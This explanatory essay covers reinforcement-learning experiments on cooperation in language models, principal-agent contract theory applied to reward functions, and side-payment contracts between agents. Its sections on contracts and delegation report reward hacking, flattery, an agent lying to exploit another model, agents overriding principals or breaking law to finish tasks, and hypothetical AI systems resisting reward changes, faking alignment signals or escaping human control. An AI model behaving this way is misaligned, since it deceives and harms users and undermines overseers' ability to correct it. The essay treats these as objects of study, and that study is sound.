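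Tennant and colleagues used these rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google language model with about two billion parameters. The payoffs were 4 for a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. The prompt included the payoff table and the previous round's moves, but it labelled the moves "action1" and "action2" and didn't mention the prisoner's dilemma. The model played against either a tit-for-tat opponent or another copy of itself that was learning at the same time. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, each ending in one update, with a penalty of 6 for any output that wasn't a legal move. They averaged the results over five runs.

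When the model was rewarded with its own payoff, it learned to defect almost every time, even against tit-for-tat. Over many rounds this lowered its own payoff, since steady cooperation would have earned it 3 per round instead of 1. The model probably learned to defect because each reward covered only a single move, so training gave it little incentive to account for later rounds.

With the utilitarian reward, the model learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat. With the rule-based reward, it almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated, and it also came to cooperate more in general, which the reward did not require. With the combined reward, it cooperated about half the time but still avoided defecting against cooperators.

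Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a model could unlearn selfishness. They rewarded it with its own payoff for 500 episodes, then with one of the two moral rewards for another 500. By the end of training it had only partly stopped defecting, but in later tests it behaved much like the models that had received a moral reward from the start. They use "unlearning" to mean a change in the model's priorities and don't claim that it forgot the selfish strategy.

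### Did the model learn a principle or a move?

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to four other games, played against an opponent that moved at random. They renamed the moves "action3" and "action4" so the models could not just repeat the words that had earned rewards. The rule-based model still almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated.

The utilitarian model did less well. It cooperated almost every time, regardless of the payoffs and the opponent's last move. In one of the games, both players get 4 if both make the move labelled as defecting and only 1 if both "cooperate", so always cooperating can't maximise the total. The model had apparently learned to make a particular kind of move rather than to maximise the total. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it became biased towards cooperation because cooperating was always best in the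 training game, or that it couldn't take account of the opponent's previous move.

The models also attached meanings to the original labels and could not adjust when the researchers swapped what "action1" and "action2" stood for. When a prompt mentioned a game but gave no payoffs, the models still tended to choose the label that matched their training, and the selfish model still tended to exploit cooperators. Tennant and colleagues think the learned values may affect choices in anything presented as a game, but acknowledge that a model could simply have learned to prefer the first of two numbered labels.

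The wording of the prompt is another complication, because it requested the highest-scoring action even when training rewarded a different one. The morally trained models therefore learned to answer that request with a move that might not earn the most points. This makes it harder to tell whether they would follow the same principle under a different instruction.

Tennant and colleagues trace rule-based ethics to Kant, but their rule leaves out his best-known test, which asks whether you could want everyone to act on your principle. A simple version for machines would be to choose the move that would give you the most if both players made it. Rose would then always cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives her 2 and mutual defection gives her 1, and a defector could exploit her forever. This version would also pick the right move in the game where "defecting" together yields 4. It fails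 in Bach or Stravinsky, another of the test games, where both players want to make the same move but one prefers that they cooperate and the other that they defect. If each chooses the move it would like both to make, they choose differently and get nothing. To apply the test properly, an agent would need a principle that describes more than a single move, such as "take turns".

### When kind agents meet greedy ones

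The utilitarian reward doesn't protect against exploitation, because Rose keeps giving Bill caps even if he defects in every round. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using a game that requires conversation. In each round, two models divide ten coins, which are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. The models' private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine who values the coins more. The models exchange messages about their hands, and then each proposes how many coins to take. They do best on average by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever values them more.

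Piche and colleagues trained some copies of the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on their own payoffs and others on the sum of both players' payoffs. They trained a third group with a method called Advantage Alignment, which makes the learning process itself reciprocal. An *advantage* measures how much better or worse a move turns out for a player than usual. Leaving aside the discounting of earlier rounds, each of Rose's moves gets reinforced in proportion to

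her advantage now + β × Bill's advantage now × the sum of her past advantages,

where β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose β is 1 and cooperating leaves Rose 1 worse off than usual and Bill 2 better off. If her past advantages add up to 2, the result is −1 + 4 = 3, and she learns to cooperate more in that situation. If they add up to −2, it is −5, and she learns to cooperate less. She becomes more helpful when the game has been going well for her and less helpful when it has not.

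The average payoffs per round in the coin game were:

| First agent, trained on | Second agent, trained on | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of payoffs | Sum of payoffs | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of payoffs | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
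| Advantage Alignment | Sum of payoffs | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the sum come close to the maximum of 50 with each other, but against a greedy agent they earn less than greedy agents earn with each other. Reciprocal agents lose little to greedy ones, though they earn less together than agents trained on the sum. When paired with unconditional cooperators, they take the larger share, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator did. The unconditional cooperators still earn more than greedy agents would with each other.

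Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to beat a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent's payoff rose as its opponent's fell. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more, and the larger model went along with this. Against a reciprocal agent, the new agent learned that cooperating earned more than trying to exploit its opponent.

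The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts to use it on a model from another family, Olmo3, ended in malformed output. The method also requires access to both agents' rewards during training, though not afterwards. That is easy in a laboratory where one team owns both agents, but a company training its agent against a competitor's agent would have to estimate that agent's rewards.

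### Inferring what a partner values

An agent trained in one game may learn habits that don't suit the next. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that has no rule for any particular game. Theory of mind is the ability to explain behaviour by the beliefs and desires behind it. Their *Bayesian Reciprocator* uses other players' actions to infer what they value, and cares about them to the extent that it thinks they value others in the same way. With two players, its utility is

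own payoff + B × partner's payoff,

where B is the probability it assigns to the partner being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. In Rose and Bill's game, cooperating changes this by −1 + 2B, so Rose should cooperate if B is more than 1/2. In general, B must exceed the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit, which was also the threshold for the chance of meeting again and for the chance of knowing a stranger's record.

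The agent starts with B at 1/2 and divides the rest of its belief equally among the other possible types. Suppose there are two other types, a selfish one and an altruist who values both payoffs equally. Suppose also that handing over a cap now gives the other player 3 instead of 2. If Bill hands over his cap, he is probably not selfish, and B rises to 2/3 (ignoring mistakes). If he keeps it, B falls to nearly zero.

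Bill's refusal means something different if Rose had already refused him. A Bayesian Reciprocator in his position would take her for a selfish player and keep his cap as well. Only the altruist would still give, so B rises to 2/3 here too. To reason this way, Rose must infer what Bill believes about her, including what he thinks she believes about him, and so on. The agent avoids this endless chain by estimating what an outsider would conclude from everything both players have seen. It can then tell a justified refusal from a selfish one, as Sugden's rule of good standing does, without a programmer writing that rule.

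Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated populations of ten, where the options and payoffs differed in every interaction. The average benefit was 5, the average cost was 1, and 2.5% of actions went wrong. Selfish players won when each pair met only once or twice, but the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when pairs met three or more times. Unchanged, it also succeeded when players never met twice, if enough of them could observe each other's actions. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, it outcompeted tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift and extortionate rules in nearly all the conditions tested. The older cooperative rules broke down once more than about 10% of moves went wrong, while the Bayesian Reciprocator tolerated two to three times that rate.

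It was more sensitive to mistakes in perception. When players relied on observing others, selfish types won once players misperceived 7.5% of actions, because each player wrongly assumed everyone had seen the same thing.

The Bayesian Reciprocator shares the fault that Gauthier saw in Danielson's agent. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Reciprocator a parochial cooperator because it values only those it recognises as its own type. An altruist is a different type, so once the Reciprocator is sure that it has met one, B is close to zero and the altruist's welfare no longer counts.

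A cheat might try to pass for a Bayesian Reciprocator. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can imitate the agent's behaviour without adopting it, and that a few defections would expose a cheat that only looks like a cooperator. Detection after a few defections is reassuring when no single interaction matters much, but it may come too late to stop a program that cooperates until the stakes are high enough and then defects once.

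### What counts as cooperating outside the game?

Tennant and colleagues illustrate the prisoner's dilemma with two flatmates, each of whom can clean the flat or wait for the other to do it. Before training an agent on this case, somebody has to decide that cleaning counts as cooperating, and whether a flatmate who cleans badly, or who is ill and waits, has defected. The rule-based reward doesn't resolve these questions, because it applies only after somebody has classified the partner's last action.

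Tennant and colleagues reply that their method can in theory apply wherever a payoff table captures the morally important choices. They also hope that a language model's understanding of words will help it carry a principle from one situation to another. Their results support this only among small games with similar prompts. Piche and colleagues found a similar limit when they told an untrained model to play a strategy like tit-for-tat. The model did so in the prisoner's dilemma, which had two labelled moves, but the instructions did not produce robust cooperation in the coin game or in a game about dividing items.

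Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid labels. Their agent considers only what each option would give each player, so it needs to know everyone's payoffs in a common unit. They acknowledge that real choices involve many kinds of goods and personal tastes, and intend the agent to compare only how much others care about people's welfare. They warn that if it also compared tastes, it might start to favour its own group.

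Tennant and colleagues see a practical advantage in writing a model's values down as a formula. Training on human ratings leaves the values implicit, whereas anyone can inspect a formula and object to it before training begins. For example, a reader can see that the utilitarian reward in their version of Chicken is higher when one player gets 4 and the other 1 than when each gets 2.

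## Is a reward function a contract with a machine?

A reward function sets what a learning agent gains from each action, much as a contract can set what a worker earns from each result. Economists have long studied how a principal should pay an agent with different interests. If the comparison holds, people who design reward functions can use what economists know about how such contracts go wrong.

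Suppose Rose hires Bill to sell a batch of caps while she is away. If he makes no effort, the chance that he sells them is 0.4. If he works at it, the chance is 0.8, but the effort costs him 1. Rose can't see whether he works, only whether the caps sell, so she offers him a payment *w* if they do and nothing if they don't. Bill will work only if

0.8*w* − 1 ≥ 0.4*w*,

which means that *w* must be at least 2.5. This is the *incentive compatibility* constraint: under the contract, the action that the principal wants must be the agent's best choice. There is also a *participation* constraint, which requires that the agent do at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it. If Bill would otherwise get 0, then 0.8*w* − 1 must be at least 0, so *w* must be at least 1.25. The first constraint is stricter, and Rose has to offer 2.5.

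Bill's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 2.5 − 1 = 1, although he would have taken the job for an expected payoff of 0. Economists call this surplus an *agency rent*. If Rose could watch Bill, she could pay him 1 for working; because she can't, she pays 2 on average. Suppose a sale is worth *V* to her. Bill's effort adds 0.4*V* on average, so it is worth its cost of 1 whenever *V* is above 2.5, but Rose gains by paying for it only if *V* is above 5. When *V* is between 2.5 and 5, worthwhile work doesn't get done because nobody can verify it. This is a *moral hazard* problem, meaning one in which the agent's action is hidden.

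*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a standard remedy, which is to sell the project to the agent. If *V* is 4, Bill can buy the caps for 2 and keep whatever they sell for. He expects 0.2 if he works and −0.4 if he doesn't, so he works, and Rose gets 2 instead of the 1.6 she would expect if he didn't work. But he needs the money to buy the caps and must accept a one-in-five chance of losing 3.

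### Paying for what can be measured

Employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of what workers produce, although on this account they should use bonuses widely. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain the fixed wages by noting that most jobs involve several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers have a reason to drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking.

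Their main example is a building contractor whose client can measure timely completion but not courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the contractor, Bill, is happy to work eight hours a day without a bonus and will divide the hours as his client, Rose, asks. If he spends *a* hours on careful work and *b* hours on finishing quickly, the result is worth *a* × *b* to her. Four hours on each gives 16. If Rose adds even a small bonus for speed, Bill gains by moving every hour from care to speed, and the value falls to 0. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if Rose can measure speed perfectly and Bill doesn't mind risk.

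The result is this stark because an hour of one task costs Bill exactly as much as an hour of the other, and because the job is worthless without care. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the measure is exact, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which effort on the unmeasured task raises its own marginal cost. If B₁ and B₂ are both 2 and the ratio is 1/2, the best bonus is 1, whereas it would be 2 if the tasks didn't compete. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be higher.

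Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research that fits the theory. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure. They also suggest remedies other than pay, such as giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable ones to another, or restricting what workers may do besides the job.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multi-task model to *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designer wanted. In this version, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its output, guided partly by the evaluation and partly by the designer's true priorities. Suppose a pleasant tone and accuracy matter equally, the evaluation covers only tone, and the two influences are equally strong. The agent then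 gives tone a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 1/2. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into tone instead of the 50% the designer would want.

Wang and Huang explain flattery by AI systems in a similar way. Human raters have trouble telling a pleasing wrong answer from an uncomfortable right one, so a reward based on their ratings gives too much weight to pleasing the user. They also expect the problem to get worse as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so a testing budget that doubles with the number of tools will cover a smaller share of the pairs.

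They overstate their result when they present this distortion as inevitable under any finite evaluation. Their proof assumes that the score gives no weight to the qualities it doesn't cover, but a single overall rating that weighed every quality correctly would cause no distortion. The proof also doesn't show that the loss must be large. In the example, it is about 5% of the best achievable value, and many pairs of tools may hardly matter.

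### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

Rose could avoid these distortions if she could write a contract that set Bill's pay for every action in every situation. Economists call this a *complete contingent contract* and have largely stopped expecting to see one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

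An *incomplete contract* is one that leaves out what to do in some situations that may arise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is an incomplete contract too, and for much the same reasons:

| Why a contract has gaps | The counterpart in a reward function |
|---|---|
| The parties don't think of every situation | The designer overlooks a side effect |
| Thinking through and drafting more terms costs too much | The designer stops adding rare cases |
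| A court could not verify the relevant facts | Nobody knows how to make the agent learn the relevant distinction |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | The designer expects to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designer expects someone else to fill the gap |
| One party hides information to get better terms | The designer withholds information to improve training, or an advanced agent hides information to keep its present reward |

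Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it with the game's points. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets without finishing the race. A careful designer could have prevented that failure, but they argue that a designer who fixes every known mistake should still expect others, just as a good lawyer expects gaps in a well-drafted contract. They conclude that designers should look for the best incomplete reward and stop treating each gap as an accident.

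Contracts can still leave out contingencies when language models draft them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language-model agents that negotiated contracts and found that they failed to add useful clauses for contingencies unless prompted.

### What economics offers the designer

Economists design contracts for people who have their own interests. A machine gets its goal from its designer, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the two conflict as soon as the stated reward differs from what people actually want. They call a system in this position *weakly strategic*. The boat in the video game, for example, pursued points against its designer's interests without plotting against anyone. A *strongly strategic* system could also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people to protect its goal.

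"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" applies two results from contract theory to weakly strategic systems. The first concerns property rights. When a contract can't cover everything, somebody must have the authority to decide what it leaves open, and it is often best to give ownership to the party whose unwritten decisions matter most. Rewarding an AI system for the wider results of its work is the equivalent of selling it the firm. For example, a system that tags photographs on a social network could have a reward that depends partly on the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage. Google's photo software once labelled black people as gorillas, which probably damaged all of these, but a reward for correct tags might have treated it as one error among many. In practice, though, a single tag has almost no visible effect on revenue, and revenue is itself an incomplete measure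 of what people value.

The second result concerns agents with several tasks. Designers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is harder to reward it for letting other drivers merge. They may therefore do better to weaken the reward for arriving quickly, or in some cases to leave out a measurable goal.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard their suggestions for strongly strategic systems as more speculative. One draws on Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's work on authority in organisations. An employee has less reason to investigate a problem if the boss has both the right and the knowledge to overrule the answer, so a boss may get better work by staying uninformed. Similarly, giving people the information they need to supervise an AI system could change how the system behaves.

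Another suggestion is to treat a system's requests for human input as a signal that it is well aligned. A badly aligned system loses more by letting a person decide, because the person's choice will be further from its own. But a system could fake the signal by asking only about decisions on which it already agrees with people. Renegotiation is also a problem. An employee may demand payment for accepting new terms, and a powerful AI system may similarly resist a new reward function unless the change leaves it no worse off as measured by the old one. The first reward function therefore affects how hard it will be to replace. An agent that is uncertain about its true goal may be easier to correct, because it has a reason to value what people tell it.

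### The terms nobody writes down

These results help a principal manage gaps in a contract, but they don't fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main argument is about how people fill such gaps. It starts with a robot that is rewarded for each box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't account for vases. A human worker paid per box would walk around the vase, even if the contract didn't mention it.

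The worker does so because her contract includes more than its written words. Courts read *implied terms* into agreements, and employers, colleagues and customers have expectations and enforce them by criticizing or by taking their business elsewhere. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they make the agreement, so they can safely leave much of it unwritten.

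Suppose Rose tells a shopping agent, "Get me a red cap by Friday, as cheaply as you can," and sets its reward at 30 minus the price if the cap arrives on time. The agent finds three plans:

| Plan | Price | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a cap from a shop | 20 | 10 |
| Talk down a private seller by falsely claiming that his cap is a fake | 12 | 18 |
| Order a cap, then claim a refund by saying that it never arrived | 0 | 30 |

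Anyone running this errand would understand, without Rose writing it down, that "as cheaply as you can" means by honest methods, that the cap should fit her, and that they should ask before buying if the only red cap in town cost ten times the usual price.

To choose the first plan, the agent must subtract more than 8 for the lie and more than 20 for the fraud. Subtracting the expected punishment would not be enough, because a fine of 100 with a 10% chance of detection comes to only 10, which leaves the fraud worth 20. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead want the agent to predict whether a community *would* judge the action wrongful, and to count that judgement as a loss. They compare this to guilt and shame, which people can feel about things that nobody has discovered. But if the loss is fixed, the agent will still choose fraud when its advantage over the honest plan exceeds that loss,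 so some implied terms have to be prohibitions. For example, if the agent subtracts 25 for fraud and the only honest cap costs 28, fraud is worth 5 and the honest plan is worth 2.

The designer also could not simply add a list of rules. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, and wrong again if the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing down all of a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They claim that an AI system must learn to work out, as the worker does, how the people around it would judge an action in its context.

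Learning to predict what a community condemns differs from learning what the user wants. Even a perfect model of Rose's preferences would not rule out the false refund claim, because she might not mind if her agent cheats a stranger. The contract term that forbids the claim comes from the community. But an agent that learns the community's norms this way will also pick up the unjust ones.

### Law as a source of missing terms

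*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a survey by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including Hadfield, develops the legal side of this idea. It defines *legal alignment* as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Legal alignment differs from regulating the companies that make AI, and it doesn't require giving AI systems legal rights.

They describe three ways of using law. The most direct is to have a system obey the rules that would apply to a person doing the same job, which would rule out the false refund claim. Designers can also borrow methods of legal interpretation. An instruction such as "uphold fairness" is vague, and judges have centuries of practice applying vague rules to new cases. The third way is to copy legal structures. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, sometimes requires an agent to ask the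 principal for clarification and limits what the agent may delegate. Under such a rule, Rose's agent would ask about the overpriced cap.

Kolt and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate way to fill the gaps than principles written by an AI company, because in a democracy the public can influence the law and challenge it in court. Law is also more detailed, since courts have tested it on real disputes. Kolt and colleagues call it a lower bound, because a lawful act can still be wrong and the law doesn't cover every requirement of a task, such as that a cap should fit. Designers would also have to decide which country's law applies when the user, the servers and the people affected are in different places. Some legal concepts, such as criminal intent, may not suit machines.

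When Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018, no AI system could have explained why the refund plan was fraud. Developers now train language models on large collections of statutes and cases, but a model that knows a rule may still fail to follow it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents would break European Union law while carrying out ordinary, harmless requests in six areas of law. Giving them the text of the regulation improved compliance but did not ensure it. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tended to put finishing the task ahead of legal limits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked for both the ability to recognise wrongful actions and a tendency to give them negative weight. The agents in these tests fell short on at least the second.

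### Where the analogy breaks

Bill can turn Rose down, so her contract has to satisfy a participation constraint. A model in training cannot refuse its reward function and needs no wage. Its reward is a number that guides changes to its weights, so a reward of 2.5 costs the designer no more than a reward of 1.25, and the designer can make it negative. The designer therefore does not face Rose's difficulty in paying for effort when a sale is worth between 2.5 and 5. The measurement problem remains, because training can reinforce only what the reward function measures.

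Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of a fixed wage works for a teacher who would teach creative thinking anyway, but a model learns nothing from a reward that stays the same whatever it does. Weakening the reward for a measurable task helps only if something else, such as earlier training, already inclines the model towards the tasks that nobody measures.

A larger difference is that an employer takes the worker's preferences as given, while a designer shapes them. A designer who could install exactly the right goal would need no incentives. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that designers can't do this yet because they choose the training but can't be sure what goals it will produce. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code. The model also suggested that a user who was having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin,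 though it hadn't been trained to give such advice.

Most users didn't design the model they use, so it comes to them with tendencies already in place, as an employee does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the principal-agent model from economics fits such cases, because language-model agents have information their principals lack and may have goals their principals don't share. But before offering such an agent a contract, someone has to check that it responds to one. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats this as something to measure, since a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can change in response to it. The incentives it proposes for a long-lived personal assistant include reputation and whether the assistant keeps its memory. Whether a machine can be paid or punished in any fuller sense is a separate question.

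### When the agent is a company

The agent again earns a wage when it is the company that runs the model. Many providers charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the customer can't see how the model produced them. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) points out that a provider paid this way gains by making answers longer than necessary or by secretly using a cheaper model.

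One possible contract pays the provider a share of the value of the result. The provider chooses a model and how many tokens to use, and each extra token improves the result by less than the last. Suppose a cheap model can reach at most 60% accuracy on a task and a better one at most 90%. The provider needs at least a 4% share to make running the cheap model worthwhile, and at least 9% for the better one. If only one model existed, the customer's best offer would be the square root of that model's minimum share, which is 20% for the cheap model and 30% for the better one.

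A 30% share isn't enough when the provider can choose which model to run, because it earns more by running the cheap one. It switches to the better model only at a share of about 42%. If each point of accuracy is worth 1, the customer keeps about 41 at that share, compared with 38 if she offers 20% and accepts the cheap model. If she could verify which model the provider ran, she could offer 30% and keep 44. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their formulas to the performance of open-weight models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. In simulations, a customer and a provider that both learned by trial and error settled close to the predicted contract.

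Paying for results requires somebody to judge them, which also costs money. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), Saig, Garbuz and colleagues design contracts that begin with a cheap check and add an expensive one only when it is worthwhile. They tested the idea on existing data from three OpenAI models' answers to 805 prompts, using answer length as the cheap check. Under the best contract, the customer paid 3 cents for a long answer without further evaluation. People compared each short answer with a reference answer, and the customer paid 47 cents if they preferred the short one. The provider earned most by using the most expensive model. The customer expected to gain $1.00 per question, 14% more than under the best contract with a fixed evaluation rule. These figures assume a good answer is worth $2 to the customer.

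Random inspection looks even cheaper. Saig and colleagues show that a customer can push the expected cost of inspection towards zero by making inspections ever rarer and raising the payment for passing one. No real customer could make the enormous payments this would eventually require, so the model needs a limit on the payments a customer can promise. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) extends this line of work to monthly subscriptions and other services with no fixed end.

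### Does delegation get worse as agents get smarter?

Some people fear that principals will lose control of AI agents much more capable than themselves. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described one version, in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, some of them come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control of the future. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that this doesn't fit the large literature on principals and agents. He points out that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents, and that agents in their models still tend to earn modest rents. He asks whether a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with more capable advisers, and puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is a special case.

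The sales example gives him some support. If Bill becomes better at selling, so that the effort costs him only 0.5, Rose can offer a bonus of 1.25 instead of 2.5, and Bill's rent falls from 1 to 0.5.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) first reply that Christiano's scenario doesn't need unusually high rents. Ordinary rents could let AI systems accumulate wealth and influence, and the damage would come later, from how they used them. Standard models measure the rent but don't cover what the agent does with it.

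Their second reply concerns accidents, in which an AI system does something harmful that nobody foresaw. In nearly all the models, the principal knows every action open to the agent. Suppose Bill discovers that he can forge a sale, which costs him 0.5 and always earns him the bonus. At a bonus of 2.5, he gets 2 by forging and 1 by working. Raising the bonus only widens the gap, and Rose may lose the caps as well as the money. The economist's perfectly rational agent always chooses the best action listed in the model. An agent that thinks of unlisted actions is clever in a different way, and the usual calculation sets no limit on the harm it can do.

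Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the agent reasons better than the principal and found only two papers. They added that results in this field depend heavily on the details of each model and so may not carry over to new cases. Hanson replied in the comments that one can say this of any theory. He argued that real employers are often unaware of what their employees could do. If models that leave this out explained real cases badly, he said, economists would have had every reason to build better ones. Economists had told Carlier and Davidson that models of unawareness teach little, because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption.

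Hanson is right that the literature doesn't predict disaster, but most of its models exclude by assumption the surprise people fear, so the modest rents they predict are weak evidence that it won't happen. Experiments on AI agents might be more informative. One comment under Hanson's post cites a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson, in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple shopping task. The study shows a conflict of interest, but results from two early models can't establish whether that conflict grows with intelligence.

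The models also assume that someone will enforce the contract. A child monarch with brilliant advisers relies on courts, guards and rival advisers to keep each adviser honest. Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, objected to Hanson that such institutions might not be able to restrain advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson accept this for the most pessimistic scenarios. In other scenarios, they expect people to notice that they can't enforce contracts with AI systems and stop using the systems. One commenter doubted that people would notice in time.

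## Can AI agents bind each other by contract?

In the sales example, Rose wrote the contract and Bill could only accept or reject it. In the cap game neither player is in charge, but they can still agree on a *side payment*, a transfer between players promised in advance and conditional on their moves.

### A payment that removes the dilemma

Suppose Rose and Bill agree that a player who keeps a cap while the other hands one over must pay the other 1.5. If both keep their caps, nobody pays. A third party collects the money automatically, so neither can back out. The payoffs become:

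| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Rose defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Rose now gets 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever Bill does. In general, if the payment is *t*, a lone defector gets 3 − *t* and a lone cooperator gets *t*. Cooperating is better against a cooperator when 2 > 3 − *t*, and better against a defector when *t* > 1. The first condition also simplifies to *t* > 1, so any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant.

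When the fine of 1.5 for cheating a cooperator went to a third party, it only turned the game into a stag hunt. Paying it to the victim works better because it also removes the risk of cooperating alone. The money stays between the players, so the payoffs in each cell add up to the same total as before. Both players have reason to sign, as with the fine on any defection.

### Why one-sided promises are not enough

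People often promise such payments without asking anyone's consent, as when an employer offers to match its employees' gifts to charity. Rose and Bill could likewise each announce a reward for the other's cooperation instead of negotiating. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) studied games in which players make binding public promises of this kind before choosing their moves. They found that the players may not reach the best outcome, even though they know all the payoffs, promises cost nothing to make, and a court enforces every promise.

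In the main example, two people can each contribute one unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. With Rose and Bill as the players, the payoffs are:

| | Bill contributes | Bill doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Rose doesn't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each promises the other 2 for contributing, neither gains by holding back, and both contributing is an equilibrium. But if Bill has made that promise, Rose can do better with a different one. She offers him 1.1 for every unit that *either* of them contributes. Together with Bill's promise, this gives:

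| | Bill contributes | Bill doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Rose doesn't** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Rose is now better off not contributing, whatever Bill does. Bill can foresee this and contributes alone, because 0.1 is better than 0. Rose gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3. Her promise to pay Bill if she contributes cancels part of the reward he offered her for contributing. Bill could do the same to her, so the original pair of promises won't last.

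Jackson and Wilkie test such cases with the *solo payoff*, the amount a player could secure if nobody else could make promises. Here Rose could pay Bill just over 1 to contribute alone, leaving her with just under 3, and Bill could do the same with Rose. An outcome can survive only if it gives each player at least the solo payoff, and no outcome here gives both of them 3.

In the cap game, Rose could pay Bill just over 1 to hand over his cap while she keeps hers. That would leave her with just under 2, no more than she gets from mutual cooperation, so cooperation barely passes the test. If a lone defector got 3.5 instead of 3, the solo payoff would be 2.5 and cooperation would fail it, although the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Promises can also do harm, and Jackson and Wilkie give an example of a game whose efficient equilibrium disappears once the players can make them.

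The contract for 1.5 avoids this problem if both players have to accept it and neither can add promises afterwards. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that efficiency requires roughly this kind of agreement, which rules out later one-sided offers. A third party who holds a deposit can also help. With three or more players, Rose can commit herself by promising to pay each of the others a large sum if she defects. A single player who wanted to cancel that commitment would have to refund Rose for what she pays everyone, whereas with two players Bill only has to promise to return his own share.

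Jackson and Wilkie argue that the order in which players make promises matters little, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that, with two players, certain efficient equilibria are easier to preserve when the players take turns making offers.

### Learning agents that sign contracts

Researchers had already tried letting learning agents give each other some of their reward, a method called *gifting*. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Get It in Writing* (2022; journal version 2024) that gifting cannot change a game's equilibria. They instead let agents commit to transfers before playing.

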